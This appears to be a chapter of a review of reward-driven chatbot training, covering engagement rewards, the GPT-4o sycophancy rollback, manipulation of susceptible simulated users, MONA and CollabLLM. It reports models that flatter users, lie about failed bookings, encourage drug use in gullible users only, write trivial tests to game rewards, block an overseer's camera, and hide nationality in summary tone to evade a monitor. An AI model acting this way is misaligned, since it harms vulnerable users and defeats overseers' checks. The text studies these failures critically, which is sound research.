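The computation guidance needs depends mainly on how often the scorer runs and how many alternatives the model writes. In the summarisation test, token-by-token guidance took 29 minutes, FaRMA took 5 and a retrained model took 2. The Length Value Model needed 1.9 times the normal decoding time even when it skipped most tokens. When the value model scores blocks of 4,096 tokens, it accounts for well under 1 per cent of the computation, but the generator writes roughly three million tokens per problem with a budget of 256 solutions.

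Guidance saves less training than its proponents suggest, because the value function itself has to be trained. Rashid and colleagues trained FaRMA for summaries on four graphics processors for 70 minutes, a total of 280 processor-minutes. Their DPO model took 150 minutes on one processor of the same type, using a technique that trains only a small number of added weights. On those figures, DPO needed less computation both to train and to run. Liu and colleagues estimate that their value function needs half as much training computation as DPO, but they don't count the extra computation for each reply.

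The case for guidance is stronger when the goal or the model changes often. Mudgal and colleagues found that guiding for helpfulness made replies longer. A length penalty during decoding restored the original length but made the replies somewhat less helpful. Their scorer also worked on two larger PaLM 2 models without further training. Liu and colleagues trained a value function on replies from a 3-billion-parameter model, and it raised the rewards of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters by similar amounts. The AIME result for Value-Guided Search shows that such transfer can fail on long reasoning.

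A guided decoder can only choose among continuations that the base model proposes. Liu and colleagues, whose method considers only the most probable tokens at each step, list this restriction as a limitation but note that it also keeps the text coherent. Reinforcement learning starts from the same model, but each round of training can make a rare kind of reply common enough to build on in the next. Retraining the value function repeatedly has a similar but weaker effect, because the proposals still come from the original model.

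Both approaches can exploit errors in the reward model, so Mudgal and colleagues compared methods only at KL divergences below 10. Guidance is also subject to errors in the value function, which has to predict the reward model's score from part of the text. In the summarisation test of Liu and colleagues, reward began to fall with the older value functions once the KL divergence exceeded 0.4. The value functions' prediction errors caused this fall, since the reward was measured with the reward model itself.

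Developers can also combine guidance with fine-tuning. Mudgal and colleagues applied their scorer to a model already trained with DPO, although the scorer had learned from the original model. At a KL divergence of about 5 from the original, the combination needed 8 samples per block to match the result of guidance alone with 32.

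## Chatbots optimised for engagement and approval

A reward model for dialogue usually learns from paid raters' comparisons of replies. A company with a popular chatbot has a cheaper source of scores in its users, who show what they like by continuing to talk, returning the next day or pressing a thumbs-up button. These outcomes are easy to record and come from the people the chatbot is supposed to serve, but people can keep talking to a chatbot, or approve of its replies, without being better off.

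### Keeping people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional heroes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on its users' behaviour. The researchers had fine-tuned the language model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), on novels because training on ordinary collections of dialogue made its replies bland.

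The reward model, a version of GPT-2, predicted whether a reply was engaging. The researchers tried three ways of labelling past replies:

- **Continuation.** A reply was good if the user sent at least $K$ more messages after it. With $K = 1$, only the last reply in each conversation was bad.
- **Retries.** A reply was bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.
- **Star ratings.** A reply was good if the user gave it at least a certain number of stars, out of four.

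At each turn, GPT-J wrote four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N with a very short-sighted outcome, because with $K = 1$ the continuation score is only the chance that the user sends another message.

The company evaluated the method with A/B tests, in which it randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot. It first ran short tests, usually for twelve hours, to compare the average length of conversations. Versions that beat the previous best went on to a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. That test measured retention, the share of users who came back on a given day after their first conversation.

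With a reward model trained on 24 million labelled replies, conversations were on average about 50 per cent longer than without one. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to this gain, and a tenfold increase in the reward model's size added about 5. Choosing from 16 replies instead of 4 lengthened conversations by a further 14 per cent but took four times as much computation. Delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

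The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 70 per cent in conversation length, but the largest gain in its results is 54 per cent. About 17 points of that came from switching to a different fine-tuned version of GPT-J. The paper also has placeholders in place of some figures, so its details should be treated with some caution.

The 30-day test compared reward models trained on different labels, and its results are more surprising:

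| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 points, so the ranking could be partly chance, but longer conversations were clearly not the main reason people came back. The changes are relative to a group without a reward model. If 10 per cent of that group had still been using the app on day 30, a 30 per cent gain would raise that share to 13 per cent.

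Irvine and colleagues argue that engagement is the right goal for these chatbots because people use them for entertainment. Scoring replies by their similarity to a reference would penalise creative answers, and paid ratings are expensive and subjective. A user who enjoys a conversation will probably continue it and return for more. Users' own ratings were less informative, since 84 per cent were four stars. Reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10 per cent.

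This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that plays a character in an adventure story, but weaker for one that acts as a friend or mentor, since a good mentor sometimes tells people things that make them want to leave. The labels do not distinguish users who are having fun from users who cannot stop. The study did not measure whether users became happier or lonelier, or whether time on the app replaced sleep or time with other people. It also did not analyse which kinds of reply the reward model scored highest.

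The measure of conversation length also left out the longest conversations. On one day, half of the conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 per cent had more than 500 and 0.1 per cent had more than 5,000. Because a few very long conversations can dominate an average, the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes the average more reliable, but it excludes the conversations in which dependence on the chatbot would be most likely to show.

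### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

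OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of rewards for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory and included newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

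Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 20 per cent of the weight, the honest reply has the higher total, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval has 40 per cent, the flattering reply has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.68, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither reward has changed.

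OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly" off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

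The A/B test could not have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training makes a model better at getting approval, a test of approval will show an improvement whether or not the replies are more useful. Professional translators found a similar gap between score and quality in translations chosen by a metric, but ChatGPT's users often had no source text to check a reply against.

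Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that return rates also influenced the decision. Their New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and tested the best few on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going.

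OpenAI then went back to a version from March. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version. The reward that OpenAI added in April therefore cannot fully explain the sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Such reports cannot establish how often the chatbot caused the crisis, and the April update was available for only a few days. Better evidence about heavy use comes from a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either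 way, a company that judged the chatbot by how much people used it would have counted these users as successes.

### Choosing a release is also optimisation

OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not aim to hold people's attention, and that it cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes people return to a useful product. Retention is a better measure than time spent, since a chatbot that solves a problem in one minute can still score well, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

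How often users return can shape a chatbot even if it is not part of any training reward. When a company tests several versions on its users and releases the one they return to most, it is applying best-of-N to whole models instead of replies. An update meant to improve coding may also make a model more flattering. If flattery brings people back, the company is more likely to release that version, although nobody intended the change.

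Each choice between versions optimises the chatbot only weakly. Picking one of five versions supplies at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information, whereas reinforcement learning uses a score for every reply it samples. The company can choose only among versions its engineers have made, and it normally rejects those that fail other tests. However, the next set of versions usually starts from the winner, so small effects can add up.

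Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used this kind of selection deliberately on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. They optimised its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, without changing the model's weights. In each cycle, AI agents analysed recent conversations and wrote up to three new prompts. Clinicians reviewed the prompts, and the company then tested them on users for about 48 hours. It kept the prompt that most increased the share of users who returned the next day, or the existing prompt if none did better.

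Over eight cycles, the measured gains compound to 29.4 per cent. This is too high because the winner of a noisy comparison tends to be overestimated. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by moving each result towards the average of all 19 prompts tested, moving the least certain results furthest. The gain in the first cycle, for example, fell from 5.9 to 1.6 per cent. The corrected total is 13.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.4 to 22.7. Although only two of the eight cycles had a clear winner on their own, weak selection did accumulate into a real effect.

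The researchers also checked every prompt for safety violations and sycophancy. In the fourth cycle, a prompt that asked for shorter replies raised the share of sycophantic messages from 2.7 to 13.8 per cent. Its retention was acceptable, and the researchers rejected it only because of this separate check. However, one of the two clear winners was a prompt labelled "Honest over agreeable", which raised next-day retention by a measured 5.1 per cent.

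Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a proxy for health because the app records it automatically, whereas questionnaires are burdensome and many users would not complete them. Among Ash's users, more engagement also went with greater improvement in symptoms of depression. This correlation could mean that using the app helps, or that people who feel better are more willing to keep using it. Even if use helps, the extra use that a new prompt produces may not help as much. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the new prompts' effect on symptoms, which change too slowly for a two-day test.

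### Training on the approval of susceptible users

OpenAI found the problem with its update within days because the model flattered almost everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied a case that is harder to notice, in which only a few users reward bad behaviour. They built four simulated settings:

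| Setting | What the user wants | What earns approval |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | To talk about a harmful desire, such as drug use or violence | Encouragement to act on it |
| Booking | A ticket, although the booking tool fails and the user cannot see this | Not having to hear about the failure |
| Advice | Help in deciding whether to try something harmful | Having tried it, because the simulated experience is pleasant |
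| Politics | An answer to a politically loaded question | Agreement with the user's opinion |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot with KTO, which learns from individual replies marked good or bad. KTO therefore suits thumbs-up data better than DPO, which needs pairs of replies. In each round, the current chatbot held new conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those with especially high or low ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

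At the start, the chatbot mostly behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In the therapy setting, the chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence. In the booking setting, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. When it gave advice, it left out the dangers of what the user was considering. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

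Sampling occasionally produced a slightly misleading or encouraging reply, and each round of training reinforced those the simulated users liked. The deception emerged without anyone asking for it, as it had in the negotiating programs that learned to mislead their partners.

In the first experiments, all the users rewarded harmful replies. This is plausible when nobody can see that a booking has failed, but most people would not thank a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Their descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else.

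Training favours giving harmful advice only to susceptible users because this gains their approval without losing anyone else's. Suppose susceptible users approve of 90 per cent of harmful advice and 20 per cent of sound advice, while other users approve of 10 and 80 per cent respectively. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, sound advice for everyone earns approval 78.8 per cent of the time, and harmful advice for everyone earns it 11.6 per cent of the time. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart can reach 80.2 per cent. The extra 1.4 points come entirely from the people most likely to suffer harm, and would be hard to see in an average.

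Scores on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity often stayed the same even when all users had rewarded harmful replies. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The tests missed the change because they do not contain the cues that the chatbot had learned to respond to. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, except that here it came from ordinary training rather than an attack.

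They tried two remedies:

- They mixed standard safety examples into every round. This reduced the harm only a little, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily conclude that the problem had gone away.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully before they trained on the rest. This helped more, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to steer users away from making one, which the filter did not recognise as harmful.

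The researchers also let a trained chatbot reason in writing before it answered. It usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these justifications are weak evidence of intent. They do suggest that a developer who reads the reasoning may find a plausible excuse instead of a warning.

The main limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of. The experiments show the effect of training on such approval, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because its harmful actions always turn out to be pleasant. The susceptible users may also have been unusually easy to spot, although the chatbot still targeted them when their descriptions did not mention gullibility. The conversations lasted only one or two turns,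 so users could not find out that they had no ticket and change their rating.

A test on real people would be expensive and, in settings such as therapy, unethical. Williams and colleagues cite related evidence from Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right.

### Short-term approval or long-term outcomes

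A thumbs-up records how a user feels just after reading a reply. If the problem with approval is that it comes too early, a developer could reward the chatbot for how people are doing weeks later. But some think a longer horizon would give the chatbot more opportunities to influence the people who judge it.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute the problem to the short horizon of training. Raters usually compare replies immediately after reading them, which favours agreement and reassurance. Any harm appears later, so it never affects the rating. In the paper's example, someone repeatedly asks a chatbot about a love interest who sends mixed signals, and the chatbot answers that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is bad, but weeks of them can keep the user from facing the truth, and scoring each reply separately cannot detect this.

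They want companies to offer a mode that users can choose, with long-term well-being as its goal. The outcomes would include less regret, clearer thinking and steady progress towards the user's own aims, which the company would measure through voluntary follow-ups. Since such results are slow to arrive, they suggest three kinds of training signal:

- The cheapest is a score for features of a single reply that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone to live with uncertainty.
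- A more expensive signal comes from a value function, like those in the guided decoders.
- The most expensive is a direct comparison of whole conversations, once it is known which of them people came to regret.

They also answer some likely objections. One is that a chatbot with views about what is good for people would be paternalistic. They reply that users should be able to choose whether it carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them, and to overrule it at any time. Another is that companies could solve the problem with features such as break reminders. They respond that such features would work against a model still trained for approval. The paper does not test a chatbot with the proposed goal, so it is still unknown whether the goal would work in practice.

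Records of long conversations support the claim that scores for single replies are incomplete. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. All of the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. A language model labelled each message, and its labels matched the majority view of human annotators in 78 per cent of a sample. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. They continued more than 50 per cent longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

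These are correlations in a small group of people who had come forward because of harm. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may turn it romantic. In either case, a reward model trained to predict how long a conversation will last would give romantic replies a high score, because it learns correlations, and a decoder that used the score would send more of them.

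The logs also illustrate the danger of optimising for long-term outcomes such as continued conversation or satisfaction. A reward that arrives after a month credits everything the chatbot did in that month, including anything that changed what the user wants. A chatbot can make someone satisfied by helping with their problems, or by becoming the only one they confide in.

The retirement of GPT-4o shows how hard it is to distinguish a user's satisfaction with a chatbot from dependence on it. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the model's retirement for February 2026, 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some of them protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. In a survey of long-term satisfaction, these loyal users would have given GPT-4o excellent scores whether it simply suited them or they had come to depend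 on it.

Williams and colleagues also expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve, but their experiments do not confirm this. When they trained over as many as ten steps, the process was unstable, and the chatbot became no more harmful than with one or two. The argument against long horizons is therefore based mainly on the theory of what such a reward encourages.

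The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Anderson and colleagues propose measuring well-being instead of satisfaction, and list growing dependence as something a chatbot should watch for. A measure that counted users' independence as a benefit would penalise a chatbot that made them dependent on it. But the established questionnaires they recommend, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, rely on people's own reports, which the chatbot has had weeks to influence. Facts from outside the conversation, such as whether someone finished a course or saw their friends, are harder to manipulate, but collecting them is more intrusive. Rewards based on satisfaction at the end of a task use an intermediate time horizon.

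### Foresight without long-term rewards

A training method can take the future into account without rewarding the chatbot for what actually happens in it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose such a method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action at step $i$ to maximise

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

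so an action can be worthwhile only because of the rewards it leads to later. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help in the future. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must judge the action without seeing its results.

Suppose a lonely user mentions an invitation from a friend. The chatbot can encourage the user to go or suggest staying in to chat, and the user would rate either reply 3 points. If the user goes, the chatbot later receives 5 more ratings of 4 points each. If the user stays in, it receives 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting adds these ratings up to 23 for going and 43 for staying in, so it favours staying in. MONA doesn't count the later ratings. If an overseer adds a point for encouraging the user to go and subtracts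 one for suggesting staying in, the scores are 4 and 2. If the overseer sees no difference between the replies, the scores are equal, and the chatbot still has no incentive to keep the user at home.

The method is meant to address what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns an undeserved reward through several actions that would not earn it separately. Feigning interest in a negotiation is a similar two-step plan. Such plans are hard to catch because each step may look harmless.

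They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which even a bad program could pass. Its reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same scores, but with MONA the model earned a lower reward and wrote better programs.

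In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant whose loan it should grant, it described the finances neutrally. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it described the same finances as a cause for concern. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality detected nothing. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

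The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so it could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but even with very noisy judgements it could do so without cheating at some horizon.

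For MONA to work, the overseer must not know the results. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a rollout, in which a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. This restored the incentive that MONA was meant to remove. The model being trained learned which tone would sway the copy, and the hidden messages returned.

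MONA therefore conflicts with some proposals for reducing sycophancy. Liang and colleagues (2025) suggest showing raters a simulation of what happens after a reply before they score it, so that a pleasant but harmful answer gets a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues object that such hindsight gives a model an incentive to set up good-looking results in advance. They prefer to rely on foresight and deal with sycophancy in other ways.

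The MONA paper acknowledges that the method cannot prevent sycophancy, since a single flattering reply can earn an immediate reward. MONA would not have fixed the GPT-4o update, which added a reward for users' approval of individual replies. A model trained with MONA also still has an incentive to win over the overseer, for instance by making an action sound wiser than it is.

MONA also gives up some performance, because a model cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts thought was a mistake until later in the game. A model trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. They do not recommend the method for current systems, because they think better monitoring is enough, and present it as preparation for models whose plans people can no longer follow.

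## Training an assistant on how the conversation ends

MONA keeps later results out of the reward so that a chatbot has no incentive to arrange them. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, rewards each reply for the conversation that follows it. Its assistant helps people write documents and code and solve mathematics problems. The reward depends on whether users end up with what they wanted and how much they had to read and write to get it.

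Wu and colleagues argue that the usual training makes assistants passive. It scores one reply at a time, and an answer that looks complete scores better than a question, because a question solves nothing by itself. But people often start with a vague request, so the assistant guesses what they mean and they spend the next few turns correcting the guess. High scores for separate replies also don't guarantee a good result. In the paper's example, an assistant drafts a helpful introduction and later a helpful conclusion, but the finished article isn't coherent.

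### The multiturn-aware reward

Let $h$ be the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, $m$ a candidate reply, $g$ the user's goal, and $f$ the turns that come after the reply. The multiturn-aware reward is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h, m)}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

This is the $Q$ from the opening section, applied to a whole reply instead of a token. Wu and colleagues estimate it with dialogue rollouts, the method used by the 2017 negotiation program, but they run the rollouts only in training.

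The reward for a conversation $t$ has three parts:

$$R(t \mid g) = S(t, g) - \min\big(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1\big) + I(t)$$

- $S$ is the task score. The program extracts the final document, code or answer from the conversation and compares it with a reference or runs tests on it.
- The middle term is a cost for the tokens that the user has to read and write.
- $I$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was.

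The weight $\lambda$ is 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so the length penalty stops rising at 10,000 tokens for documents and at 2,000 for the other tasks. The original model's mathematics conversations averaged 3,400 tokens, so in many of them extra text probably added nothing to the penalty by the end.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulates the user, because a person can't be asked to answer the same message several times. Its prompt includes the user's goal, such as getting an article they are happy with, and instructions to make vague demands at first, make occasional mistakes, and end the chat when satisfied. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so the program simulates at most $w = 2$ turns ahead. It averages three of these simulations for each reply.

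One danger of training on user feedback is that the assistant can raise its score by changing what the user wants. The training program prevents this for the task score by fixing $g$ before the conversation starts, but the interactivity rating has no such protection.

Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They first had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, write several replies at each turn of simulated conversations, and ranked these by their multiturn-aware reward. The four versions use the reward as follows:

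- Supervised fine-tuning imitates the top-ranked replies.
- Offline DPO makes the higher-ranked reply in each pair more probable relative to the lower-ranked one.
- PPO starts from the fine-tuned version, samples new replies, and makes those with higher rewards than expected more probable.
- Online DPO starts from the offline version and continues with new pairs, which it ranks by simulating conversations with the current model.

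### One request, two replies

Suppose a user asks for an article about optimism (a request adapted from the paper). Reply A is a complete article. Reply B asks who will read it and what tone it should have. The simulator's prompt contains an informal article for students, which the user has not mentioned yet. If scoring stopped here, A would get the higher task score, because B contains no article and gets 0.

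The program instead simulates three futures for each reply. The numbers are invented, with $\lambda = 0.0001$:

| Reply | Simulated future | Task score | Tokens | Interactivity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user finds it too formal, and the assistant rewrites it twice | 0.32 | 2,800 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| A | The user asks for a shorter version and accepts it | 0.34 | 2,200 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
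| A | The user asks for anecdotes, then for a lighter tone | 0.30 | 2,500 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| B | The user describes the readers, and the draft suits them | 0.36 | 1,700 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| B | The user answers vaguely, and the draft is too formal | 0.29 | 1,900 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| B | The user asks for an informal tone and one small change | 0.35 | 1,800 | 0.3 | 0.47 |

The averages are 0.27 for A and 0.45 for B, so DPO trains the model to prefer B. The program then adds B and a simulated answer to the conversation and repeats the procedure to create the next training example.

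Interactivity accounts for 0.10 of B's 0.18 lead, the saving in tokens for 0.07, and the better article for only 0.01. A preference for questions can therefore come mostly from the parts of the reward that don't measure the user's result. In the real training data, the average reward for documents was 0.312 for preferred replies and 0.246 for rejected ones. For code, the averages were 0.494 and 0.207.

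### Results with simulated users

The comparison models were the original Llama and the same model with a prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions. The last column compares online DPO with the prompted model:

| | Original | Prompted | PPO | Online DPO | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 | +5% |
| Code, passes tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% | +18% |
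| Mathematics, correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% | +32% |
| Documents, interactivity | 46 | 62 | 78 | 92 | +48% |
| Code, interactivity | 22 | 34 | 41 | 52 | +54% |
| Mathematics, interactivity | 44 | 46 | 52 | 60 | +30% |

The paper's headline improvement of 18.5 per cent in task performance is the average of the first three percentages. The absolute gains are 1.8 BLEU points, 2 percentage points and 4 percentage points. On 200 mathematics problems, a gain of 4 points means eight more correct answers. The percentages look large because the starting scores are low, and a stronger base model might have less to gain.

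The headline figure for interactivity, 46.3 per cent, is an average that uses the original model as the baseline for mathematics, although the prompted model scored higher. With the prompted model as the baseline throughout, the average is about 44 per cent. A more serious problem is that interactivity is also part of the reward. The judge's instructions reserve the top rating for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a model trained on such ratings will naturally score well on them. The rise from 62 to 92 confirms that training achieved its target, but it is little evidence that the questions helped anyone.

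The task scores are better evidence because they depend on reference answers and tests. But GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, and some of the improvement may come from imitating GPT-4o's replies.

To isolate the effect of looking ahead, Wu and colleagues trained models for the document task with different rewards. Three rewards considered only the immediate reply, using a helpfulness rating, the task score, or a combination of the task score, a penalty for token use and interactivity. The other three used the full reward with windows of one, two and three turns. Every version that looked ahead had better BLEU scores, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than those that did not. Longer windows generally helped, but the researchers chose two turns to limit computation. This is good evidence for looking ahead, since the combined immediate reward has the same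 three parts as the full reward, but they compared the rewards on only one task.

The trained model also learned to ask unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues gave the version trained on code a set of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3 per cent for the original model. But it answered only 72.3 per cent of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4 per cent. On these figures, it chooses correctly between asking and answering more often than the original only if more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous.

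### A study with 201 writers

The strongest evidence for CollabLLM comes from a study in which Wu and colleagues asked 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each worker used one of three assistants (the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM) without knowing which, and exchanged at least eight messages with it.

CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6 per cent. People spent 10.4 per cent less time with it than with the original model, and 15.6 per cent less than with the prompted one, which tended to repeat its questions. Of CollabLLM's users, 56.9 per cent rated their document very good, compared with 39.3 per cent of the original model's users. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another complained of having to repeat information.

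The design may have favoured an assistant that asks questions. Before the conversation, participants had to answer at least six questions in writing about their planned document, so they had material ready. The instructions also asked them to engage thoughtfully with the assistant, for example by answering its questions. Someone who just wants a quick draft may have less patience for questions. Participants also rated their own documents, and no independent readers checked them.

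The study did not include a model trained without look-ahead, so its results support the CollabLLM recipe as a whole, including the training data from GPT-4o, but do not show that the multiturn-aware reward caused the improvement.

### Can a language model stand in for the user?

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which shares some contributors with CollabLLM, points out that no benchmark had systematically tested whether simulated users are good substitutes for people in evaluations. Two large studies in 2026 compared simulators with people, and one also measured how training with a poor simulator affects an assistant.

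In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model with a role-playing prompt similar to CollabLLM's. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' chatbot messages from the WildChat collection. Language models scored each finished conversation.

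The researchers then followed CollabLLM's study protocol with 283 new participants, but showed each of them replies from two assistants side by side. At every turn, the participant chose the better reply:

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
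| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but made no measurable difference to people. The same assistant scored 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing one, which it had not trained with. Like the negotiators of 2017, the first assistant seems to have adapted to an easy partner.

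These results make it doubtful that CollabLLM's prompted simulator was responsible for the benefit to people. They don't refute CollabLLM, because it used a larger base model, included checked task scores in its reward, and was trained on data from GPT-4o.

Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing simulator. They tested the resulting assistants on 1,024 tasks from real conversations, with language models as judges. The assistant trained with the simulator's basic prompt beat the untrained one 55.4 per cent of the time. Giving the simulator personas, such as an impatient user, raised the win rate to 61.3 per cent, while training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68.4 per cent. Using a 32-billion-parameter model for the role-playing simulator brought no significant gain, but fine-tuning a model of that size raised the win rate from 68.4 to 75.0 per cent. A more capable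 model does not automatically behave more like a user, but it can learn more from users' messages when fine-tuned.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated users' behaviour differs from people's. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, always with the same customer-service agent. They then scored each simulator on a combined index from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched people's style, use of information, requests for clarification, reactions to problems, success rates and ratings. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator scored 76.0, and GPT-4o-mini, which plays the user in CollabLLM, scored 72.1.

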